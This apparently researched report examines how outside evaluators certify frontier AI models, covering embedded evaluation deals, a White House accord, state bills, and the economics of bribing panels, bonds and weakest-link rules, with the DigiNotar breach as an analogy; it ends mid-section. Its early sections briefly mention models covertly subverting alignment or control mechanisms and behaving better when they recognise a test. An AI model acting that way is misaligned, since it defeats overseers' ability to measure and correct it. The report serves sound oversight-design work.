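# Bribery, bonds and multiple evaluators: can forfeitable deposits protect the certification of a frontier AI model?

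## Who evaluates frontier models, who pays them, and what a bond would add

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The few companies that build these models have so far been the main judges of whether they are safe. During 2026, legislators, advocacy groups and some of the developers called for outsiders to help judge safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, wrote in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessors could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company reviewing itself and could bring a wider range of expertise.

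That attraction depends on the outsiders being hard to bribe. A developer stands to gain a great deal from a favourable verdict on a model it spent a fortune building, and several of the evaluators are nonprofits with far less money. When more than one evaluator must vouch for the same model, the developer may need to bribe only the cheapest. Economists and blockchain designers have worked on a possible remedy, a deposit that an evaluator loses if its approval proves false. Whether this remedy suits frontier AI depends on who evaluates the models, who pays them, and what they certify.

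### What outsiders examine

In the simplest outside evaluation, the evaluator gives a finished model tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, and records what it can do and how it behaves. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the version of the model that the company was about to release. By then the model may already have done harm inside the company, where staff use models long before the public does. Much of the risk also lies in the company's own procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo had an interest in this argument,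 since it was preparing to work inside AI companies itself, but other researchers had made the same points earlier.

In autumn 2026, developers and evaluators turned to embedded evaluation. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with access close to an employee's, and can follow training as it happens and question the staff.

Some evaluations examine a written argument more than a model. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the catastrophic risk that might come from a model automating research and development. METR wrote a review and then updated it, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. METR's work produced a critique that led to revisions rather than a pass mark.

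Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something closer to a pass mark, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows that pattern. It examines four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to defeat the mechanisms that keep it aligned or under control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the claims, which are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A scheme that punishes false approvals needs claims like these, which are either true or false, at least in principle.

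CDT observes that it remains very difficult to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. A careful and honest evaluator will therefore sometimes approve a dangerous model, and any penalty for false approval will then fall on people who did nothing wrong.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but the differences matter here. An evaluation produces findings that readers interpret for themselves. An audit measures a company's conduct or statements against a defined standard. Certification adds a statement that the standard has been met, which customers, courts or regulators rely on without repeating the work.

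METR once had to correct the impression that it was an auditor, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines auditing in this industry as outsiders using deep access to confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. It also proposes four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a brief check from continuous scrutiny.

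In this report, an evaluator is any outside organisation that tests or audits a model or its developer and reports a verdict. A certificate is a statement, based on one or more verdicts, that the model or developer meets a specified safety standard. A false certificate is one given to a model or developer that does not meet the standard, whether because of corruption, laziness or honest error. The certification rule sets how many evaluators must approve before a certificate is issued, which may be one, a set number or all of them.

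### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

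Reports disagree about the name of one signatory. Mascellino and Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) both list Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Martinez (2026), in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*, names SpaceXAI instead, and coverage from December names SpaceX. Musk signed once, so these look like three names for one party, which makes six signatories in total.

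The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

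A company could meet the December deadline with little more than a signed contract. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore satisfy the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. It also lets developers choose their evaluators and sets no standard for passing, so an evaluator's report does not amount to a certificate.

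### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

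METR joined in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a METR team and names Accenture and SecureBio as further evaluators, with several other organisations in early discussions. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use equipment and workspace that Anthropic supplies. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive material.

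Within three weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that exception can cover. The assessment studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It used that right and added a table of what it could and could not discuss. Under this arrangement, readers can learn that evidence was removed, but they cannot check the conclusions against it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation anyway.

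OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that the programme satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge.

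The assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months, and it plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

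Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week project in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will see at least one model that is available only inside OpenAI but may not publish results about it. Transluce gives its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It keeps editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined.

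Two leading developers now have seven engagements between them with six outside organisations, since METR works with both. These evaluators study different questions under separate terms, and neither company has announced a rule for combining their verdicts. If METR were alarmed and Transluce were satisfied, there would be no procedure for deciding whether the model had passed, because these arrangements don't define a pass.

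### Laws that would create certificates

A group of state and federal proposals comes much closer to certification. They all use independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check developers against safety outcomes the government has chosen. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators, and to a version by Dean Ball that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency could, and that competition will keep their standards current.

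The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed verification organisations, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would instead have shielded developers from tort liability (civil lawsuits over harm) if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law that sets up a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

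Under these frameworks, the developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. AI Frontiers considers this the central design flaw and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. The legal benefit of certification makes the problem worse. A favourable report may improve a developer's reputation, but a certificate that weakens lawsuits against the developer has monetary value, and it is worth more to a developer that expects its conduct to look bad in court.

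| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | How many | What the verdicts become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, which hires the evaluator | At least one per company | Reports to a board committee; no certificate |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR's team uses its equipment and workspace | Three named so far | Separate assessments; no certificate |
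| OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Four | Separate assessments; no certificate |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Typically the developer, among licensed bodies | Typically the developer | No fixed panel | Audit reports to federal overseers |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, among approved bodies | Typically the developer | Up to five approved | A certificate that helps in court |
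| California SB 813 (failed) | Typically the developer, among accredited bodies | Typically the developer | No fixed panel | A certificate that shields from tort liability |

### What counts as corruption

Corruption here means any benefit that changes a verdict, such as a fee, next year's contract, a job offer, free computing power, or continued access to models that no rival evaluator can see. A threat to withdraw one of these benefits works the same way. A cash bribe is probably the least likely form. The definition leaves out intent because a certificate is just as false if the evaluator softened it to keep a client happy as if the evaluator sold it.

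The terms of the OpenAI pilot show how such a benefit can arise in the ordinary course of business. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. Even an honest evaluator in that position has something to lose by displeasing its host, and public reporting of refused requests is a sensible counterweight. This is not an allegation against Transluce, METR, Apollo, Accenture or any other evaluator. A certification scheme has to withstand possible corruption, because one that works only while everyone in it is honest offers little protection once the sums grow.

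### What a bond would add

A bond, or stake, is money that an evaluator deposits in advance and loses, in part or in full, if it is found at fault. This forfeiture is called slashing, whether software carries it out automatically or a tribunal orders it. The term comes from proof-of-stake blockchains, shared ledgers whose participants deposit funds for the right to confirm transactions. If a participant provably breaks certain rules, the software destroys some of its deposit.

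Slashing can also depend on the group, which is called aggregate slashing. It takes two forms, which an example can distinguish. Suppose that three evaluators, A, B and C, each deposit $10 million, and that a model is certified if two of them approve. A and B approve and C refuses. A year later, an investigation shows that the model never met the standard, and that A had taken a secret payment while B had worked honestly but missed the problem.

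If slashing applies only to the individual at fault, A loses its $10 million and the others lose nothing. Under collective forfeiture, every evaluator that backed the false certificate loses its bond. A and B lose $10 million each, even though B was honest, while C keeps its deposit because it refused. This gives B a reason to monitor A. A correlated penalty spares B because it applies only to parties at fault. Each offender's loss grows with the share of the total stake at fault, so the penalty is lenient towards a lone offender and harsher on a conspiracy. In the simplest version, each offender loses that same share of its bond. A's $10 million is a third of the $30 million at stake, so A loses a third of its bond, about $3.3 million. If B had also taken a bribe, two thirds of the stake would have been at fault, and A and B would each have lost about $6.7 million.

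An evaluator that takes a bribe for its verdict already risks its reputation and future work. A bond would add the loss of a known sum that someone else already holds. That could matter most for a small nonprofit, which might never be able to pay a court judgment.

No known scheme makes evaluators of frontier models post forfeitable bonds. Transluce's published terms with OpenAI cover access, payment, staffing, disputes and publication, but do not require a deposit or set a financial penalty for a wrong conclusion. The White House deadlines concern hiring and internal controls.

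Adding a bond to these arrangements would require a claim that could turn out to be false, but most current reports offer findings with caveats. Someone outside the developer would have to rule on forfeiture, whereas disputes in the Transluce pilot go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and the Foundation board's committee. Someone would also have to fund the deposit. An evaluator that accepts no fees would have to raise the money from donors, and if the developer supplied it instead, the evaluator would have little to lose from forfeiture.

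Connecticut's pilot comes closest to supplying the missing pieces. A public body approves the verifiers, and their certificates have a legal effect, so the state could in principle make a deposit a condition of approval. But if a certificate from any one verifier is enough, a developer that four of the five approved organisations have turned away can still go to the fifth.

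## When the cheapest evaluator to bribe decides the outcome

Long before anyone tested a frontier model, economists described how the weakest part of some systems sets the strength of the whole. A developer exploits this weakness when it goes from one approved verifier to the next until one says yes. Whether a group of evaluators has this weakness depends on the certification rule. If any one approval is enough, the developer needs to win over only the most pliable evaluator. The outcome depends on the most stubborn evaluator when all of them must approve.

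### Minimum, sum and maximum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link case in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, a low-lying island threatened by the rising sea. In Brooks's retelling, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and the whole island floods once the sea tops the lowest dyke. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a short correction to the original article, gives the rule as X = min(x), so the protection X that everyone enjoys equals the smallest single contribution x.

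The chapter *Economics* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* contrasts the island with a city under missile attack, where the outcome depends on the single best defensive shot. It also suggests that weakest-link problems call for a strong central authority. Medieval Venice, where one neglected flood wall could have flooded the city, gave its doge near-dictatorial powers over flood defence.

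Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, turned these cases into a model of computer systems that several people maintain. Each person chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and gains a value v if the system works. The chance that it works is P(F), where F combines everyone's efforts. F is their sum in the total-effort case, the smallest of them in the weakest-link case and the largest in the best-shot case. More of F always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the last. A person's expected payoff is

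P(F) × v − c × x

Each person therefore adds effort until one more unit would cost more than it brings in. For simplicity, let P(F) be 1 − e^(−F). A maintainer working alone then stops when the chance of failure has dropped to c/v, where c is the cost of a unit of effort and v is the value the maintainer places on success. A casual maintainer who values success at twice the cost of a unit of effort would stop at 50% reliability, while a keen one who values it at eight times that cost would continue to 87.5%.

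If efforts add up, the keen maintainer does all the work and the casual one does none, because the system is already more reliable than the casual one would have made it alone. Varian shows that, in general, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the rest free-ride. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, effort beyond the casual maintainer's level changes nothing, so the keen one stops there too and reliability is 50%. The person who cares least therefore determines how reliable the system is, but nobody free-rides, because anyone who did less would also get a less reliable system.

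Even the 50% answer is optimistic. In the weakest-link case, any equal level of effort from zero up to that point is also an equilibrium, because neither person gains by working harder than the other. Varian expects people to settle on the highest level, which both prefer. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, were less hopeful about large groups. Their players can insure themselves against a failure instead of preventing it, and a slight suspicion that somebody will slack can lead everyone to slack. If each player has a 5% chance of slacking, the chance that at least one does is 14% among three players and 40% among ten.

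Laboratory evidence supports the broad pattern. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had subjects contribute to a common good under all three arrangements. When subjects moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding is least common in the weakest-link case and most common in the best-shot case.

For evaluators, effort means how carefully they look for flaws. If one approval is enough, the least careful evaluator determines whether an unsafe model gets through, as on Anarchia. If all must approve, a single refusal blocks the certificate, so the outcome depends on the most careful evaluator. Unanimity is therefore a best-shot system, which gives evaluators the most reason to leave the work to each other. Researchers have looked for this behavior in joint financial audits.

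Varian also asked what penalty would make people work hard enough. In the weakest-link case, making one party compensate the other for every failure does not work, because a party that is sure of compensation stops trying and its own link then fails. Courts instead have to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. If a forfeited bond went to the other evaluators, they would likewise have less reason to care whether certificates were true. Giving the money to the state would avoid this particular problem.

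Varian's maintainers choose how hard to work, and nobody bribes them to stop. At the end, Varian adds an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If effort costs the attacker more than the defender, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. Otherwise the defender has to work as hard as it can. But this attacker only opposes the defender's effort, whereas a briber has to pay every evaluator whose approval it needs, so the payments add up.

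Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, come closer to bribery, because their attacker pays separately for the force it uses at each target. The attacker hits only one target in a weakest-link network, which fails if any target falls, but must attack every target in a best-shot network, which survives if any target holds. In the weakest-link case it picks its target at random, since a defender that could predict the choice would put its forces there. Similarly, if a regulator can watch only some evaluators, a developer that expects it to watch the cheapest one closely might pay a little more to bribe another.

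### The price of a false certificate

Suppose a model is unsafe, and evaluators A, B and C would each find the flaw and refuse approval unless bribed. A would approve the model for any bribe above $5 million, B for any above $25 million and C for any above $50 million. These acceptance prices reflect what each evaluator would risk by cheating, such as its reputation, future fees and any bond.

If any one approval is enough, the developer bribes A and gets its certificate for $5 million. If two are required, it bribes A and B for a total of $30 million. If all three evaluators must approve, it pays $80 million. For any panel, the cost of corruption is the least an attacker must spend to obtain the false outcome. It equals the sum of the lowest acceptance prices, counting as many evaluators as the rule requires.

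So if any one approval suffices, a certification is only as strong as its cheapest evaluator. This is not true when all must approve. A's price is then only a sixteenth of the total, and the developer cannot buy the certificate if even one evaluator refuses every bribe. An incorruptible C would make no difference under the other two rules, because the developer would never have approached C.

Whether bribery pays depends on the profit from corruption, which is the most an attacker can gain from the false outcome. If the certificate is worth $40 million to the developer, bribery pays when the rule requires one or two approvals but not when it requires three. If the certificate is worth $1 billion, as approval of a frontier model might be, bribery pays under every rule unless some evaluator would refuse a bribe of any size.

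The certification rule also determines which improvements are worth making. The table gives the cost of corruption, in millions of dollars, after various changes to the panel.

| Panel | One approval needed | Two approvals needed | All must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C as above | 5 | 30 | 80 |
| A's price rises from 5 to 35 | 25 | 60 | 110 |
| C's price rises from 50 to 100 | 5 | 30 | 130 |
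| A fourth evaluator joins, with a price of 60 | 5 | 30 | 140 |
| A fourth evaluator joins, with a price of 2 | 2 | 7 | 82 |

Where one approval suffices, a bond that raised the price of bribing A by $30 million would raise the cost of a false certificate by only $20 million, because B would then be the cheapest to bribe. A bond on C would achieve nothing unless all the evaluators had to approve. Adding evaluators never makes a false certificate more expensive if the number of required approvals stays fixed, and it can make one much cheaper. This matches Varian's finding that adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable when their costs of effort differ.

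Mistakes make bribery cheaper too. If B honestly misses the flaw, it approves the model without a bribe, and the developer pays nothing where one approval suffices, $5 million where the rule requires two and $55 million where all three must approve. The sums also treat the three prices as independent, which may overstate the cost of bribery. C might ask for less once A and B had approved, since it would not be the only evaluator to have approved the model if the truth came out.

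### One evaluator for each risk

Requiring three approvals adds little protection if each evaluator tests for a different danger. Suppose A tests whether the model helps with cyberattacks, B whether it helps with biological weapons, and C whether it covertly works against its developer. A model that is dangerous only in cybersecurity passes B's and C's tests honestly, so the developer can get a false certificate by bribing only A, for $5 million. The price would be $50 million if the model failed only C's test, and $55 million if it failed both A's and C's.

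The developer usually knows its model better than the evaluators do, and it has some influence over where the flaws are. If it cuts corners only on cybersecurity, a false certificate will always cost $5 million, the price of bribing the cheapest evaluator, even though the rule appears to add the evaluators' prices together.

OpenAI's four outside assessors divide their work in roughly this way. A certificate that combined their separate verdicts would carry four names, but perhaps only one of the four would have checked any given danger.

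Overlap between evaluators restores the protection. If A and B both tested for cyber risk and both had to approve, a false certificate for that flaw would cost $30 million. The panel as a whole would then combine the best-shot and weakest-link cases, which Grossklags and colleagues note may occur in practice. The developer would have to corrupt every evaluator covering a given risk area, but one badly covered area would be enough. Kovenock and Roberson study a collection of networks with this structure, where the attacker wins by taking any one network, and find that it never attacks more than one.

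Overlap, however, requires giving two organisations deep access to the same confidential systems, and there may not be enough qualified people to double up in every area. The arithmetic suggests starting with the areas where the evaluator who is cheapest to bribe works alone.

### A panel of the developer's choosing

The White House accord lets each developer choose its evaluators, and developers would typically do so under the state and federal proposals too. That choice can undo a strict certification rule. Suppose a regulator has licensed ten evaluators, and a developer must engage three of them and get approval from all three. The evaluators' acceptance prices, in millions of dollars, are 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The developer engages the three cheapest and bribes them for a total of $10 million. Bribing three evaluators chosen at random would cost about $70 million on average.

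In effect, the rule has changed from "all three must approve" to "any three out of ten must approve". The more evaluators the regulator licenses, the less the cheapest three are likely to cost to bribe. If the law sets no minimum panel size, the developer can hire a single evaluator and bribe it for $2 million. The developer can also get around the rule if it may dismiss an evaluator that is about to refuse and hire another. Requiring unanimous approval therefore works only if someone other than the developer decides who is on the panel.

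The choice of evaluator matters even without a bribe, because a developer can look for one who may be honest but whose tests are least likely to find the flaw.

Evaluators have little reason to stop this. Grossklags and colleagues added a "weakest target" game to the three standard ones, in which the attacker compromises only the least protected party and leaves the rest unharmed. Evaluators are in roughly this position. If A sells a verdict and is caught, the public suffers from the unsafe model and A loses its reputation, but B and C are unharmed and may even gain A's clients. Each evaluator therefore only needs to be slightly harder to corrupt than the most corruptible one. Grossklags and colleagues found that this game has no stable outcome in fixed strategies when the attack on the weakest party always succeeds, because the least protected parties each want to be slightly better protected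 than the others.

### Paying for a refusal

So far the attacker has been a developer with an unsafe model. But some people would pay to keep a safe one from being certified, most obviously a rival developer that wanted to reach the market first. Unanimity is the easiest rule for them to attack, because if all three evaluators must approve, corrupting A alone would block the certificate.

The number of refusals needed to block certification is the number of evaluators, minus the number of approvals required, plus one. The table applies this to A, B and C, assuming each would charge as much for a false refusal as for a false approval. The last column shows the chance that a safe model fails without any bribery, if each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of refusing it by mistake.

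| Rule | Price of a false certificate | Price of blocking a safe model | Chance of an honest blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one approval suffices | $5 million | $80 million | 0.1% |
| Two must approve | $30 million | $30 million | 2.8% |
| All must approve | $80 million | $5 million | 27.1% |

The bribe needed to buy a refusal is probably smaller than the table shows. An evaluator that refuses a safe model can say it was being cautious, and few people will be able to show otherwise. A bond that punishes only false approvals makes refusing even safer compared with approving, because the evaluator can't lose its deposit by refusing. It might then refuse in every doubtful case without being bribed. If approval must be unanimous, each evaluator also has a veto, and it could demand a larger contract or better access from the developer in return for not using it.

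Wrongful refusals are at least easier to notice than wrongful approvals, because the developer knows about the refusal and will complain, whereas the public does not know when an unsafe model has been certified. An appeal to a fresh panel would therefore catch some wrongful refusals, though it would also give the developer of an unsafe model another chance to get it certified.

For catastrophic risks, it seems right to accept more false refusals than false approvals, which is a reason to require unanimous or near-unanimous approval. How close to unanimity the rule should be depends on how much harm delay would do and how many evaluators are good enough to hold a veto.

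### DigiNotar and the web's weakest link

The web has relied on an any-one-suffices scheme since the 1990s. When a browser opens a secure page, it must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to that site. The site proves this with a web certificate, a signed statement that ties the key to the domain name. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) notes that they can create certificates for any name, and *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, points out that this includes names whose owners never hired them. An authority that Google has never dealt with can sign a certificate for google.com, and browsers will accept it.

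*Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), put the number of authorities on a browser's trusted list at about 600 and concluded that the whole system was only as secure as the weakest of them. Even if each authority had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach among the 600 would be about 45%.

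In 2011 the weak link was DigiNotar, a small certificate authority that mainly served the Netherlands but was trusted by every major browser. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the segment that held its signing servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Somebody used one of them, which covered Google's sites, to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and could have read people's email and collected their passwords.

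According to the *Interim Report* by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, DigiNotar found and revoked 128 rogue certificates on 19 July and about 200 more over the following ten days. It thought it had contained the problem. The public first learned of it on 28 August, when details of the Google certificate appeared. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which sat on the same servers as the signing software, so nobody could draw up a full list of certificates to revoke. Browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt.

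This was a break-in, and no evidence suggests that anyone at DigiNotar took a bribe. But the certification rule works the same way for a break-in as for a bribe. An attacker who wanted to impersonate Google only had to get past the certificate authority with the worst defences, even if Google did not use that authority. DigiNotar had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection, yet it had passed its yearly outside audits.

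DigiNotar lost its entire business, a bigger loss than any bond could impose, yet that risk had not led it to install antivirus software. A few months before the DigiNotar breach, an attacker had also breached Comodo, which held about a quarter of the market, but Comodo stayed in business. ENISA observed that removing an authority of that size would have had serious consequences worldwide, and that some might consider it too large to fail. A regulator that depended on two or three frontier evaluators might find it equally hard to punish one of them.

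Under the any-one rule, even an honest website gained little protection by paying for a more careful authority, because an attacker could still use a careless one to impersonate it. ENISA concluded that websites had little reason to choose the more secure authorities. If every safety certificate counts the same in court or in the market, developers will have just as little reason to pay for a demanding evaluator.

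### What transparency logs changed

Google responded to DigiNotar and similar breaches with Certificate Transparency, a system of logs that anyone can read. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) describes how it works. An authority submits each certificate to logs whose operators can add entries but not change or remove them. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise that the certificate is in the log or soon will be. Google's Chrome browser requires these timestamps for every certificate issued after 30 April 2018.

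*SoK* (2023), a review of log-based transparency systems, explains that browsers ask for timestamps from several logs because an authority could conspire with the operator of a single log. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate with embedded timestamps needs them from two different logs if it lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer, and at least two separate operators must run those logs. Until 2022, one of the logs also had to be Google's own. O'Brien (2022) announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that Chrome would drop that condition and rely on the requirement for separate operators instead.

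The logs made a false web certificate harder to hide. An attacker who wants to use one in secret now has to bribe at least two log operators as well as the authority that issues it, so the price of a secret attack is the sum of those bribes. The logs did not make a false certificate harder to obtain, because log operators do not check whether the authority was right to issue it. An attacker who doesn't mind exposure still has to bribe only one authority.

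Exposure also has to lead to action. *SoK* notes that only browser makers can act against a bad authority, by blocking it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) objects that monitoring detects misuse only after it happens, leaving victims to race the attacker. It proposes that independent witnesses co-sign each certificate when the authority issues it. If browsers required a set number of those signatures, that requirement would replace the web's any-one rule.

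Somebody also has to read the logs. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for one of Cloudflare's best-known internet addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft's software trusted Fina, and that an outside researcher publicized three of the certificates in September 2025, months after Fina had issued them.

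As a precaution, website owners can also publish a record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain. Other authorities are supposed to check this record before they sign. Brooks made a similar point in objecting to the story of Anarchia. An islander who distrusts his neighbour does not have to rely on the neighbour's low dyke, because he can build another across the middle of the island and enclose his own land. In Brooks's example, that means building three lengths of dyke instead of two. Some of the work is duplicated, but the islander's protection no longer depends on the weakest link.

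A bank or hospital that buys access to a frontier model could protect itself against poor performance by accepting certificates only from evaluators it trusts, or by paying for its own check. This would do less for people who never bought access but whom a dangerous model might still harm, because they depend on whichever certificate the law accepts.

A public log would also work for evaluators. Developers could still shop around, but if the log recorded every engagement when it began, and later its outcome, anyone could see that four verifiers had refused a model or quietly dropped out before the fifth approved it. Some current arrangements include parts of this, such as Transluce's right to disclose which access requests OpenAI declined.

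The comparison fails because nobody could identify a false safety certificate just by reading the log. Google can recognise a rogue certificate because it knows which ones it has ordered, but nobody has a list of the models that are truly safe. Somebody would have to examine the model again to tell a false safety certificate from a true one.

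## How evaluators become lenient without a bribe

In the bribery calculations, a developer does not have to bribe an evaluator that honestly misses a flaw. A developer can make such misses more likely without paying anyone to cheat. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays for it and which results become public. Each kind of control can make a verdict more lenient. A bond would counteract some of these effects, leave others unchanged and make at least one worse.

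### Choosing, paying and hiring again

Developers that choose their own evaluators can favour lenient ones, and over time this makes the whole field more lenient. Suppose ten evaluators differ only in how hard they look for flaws. If developers keep hiring the lenient ones, the strict ones run out of work, and after a few years most of those left will be lenient, even though each reports exactly what it finds. An evaluator that hopes for another contract also has a motive to give its client a favourable report.

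A bond works fairly well against leniency meant to win repeat business, because the evaluator risks losing a definite sum for a fee it only hopes to earn. It does less to stop developers from selecting evaluators whose tests are lenient. An evaluator that sincerely trusts its lenient tests does not expect to lose its deposit, so it has no reason to change them until one of its certificates turns out to be wrong.

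In some places the developer may also decide whether to have an evaluation at all. Kalkar and colleagues list California's SB 813 as passed in September 2026, contrary to accounts that it had failed. The version they list lets the state designate verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use one.

Reformers mostly want to change who pays evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends adopting payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the company they audit, before the sector grows much further. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Economists have tested this kind of change in a very different trade.

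### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed false reports. But in practice the regulator barely looked at the reports, because it did not believe them.

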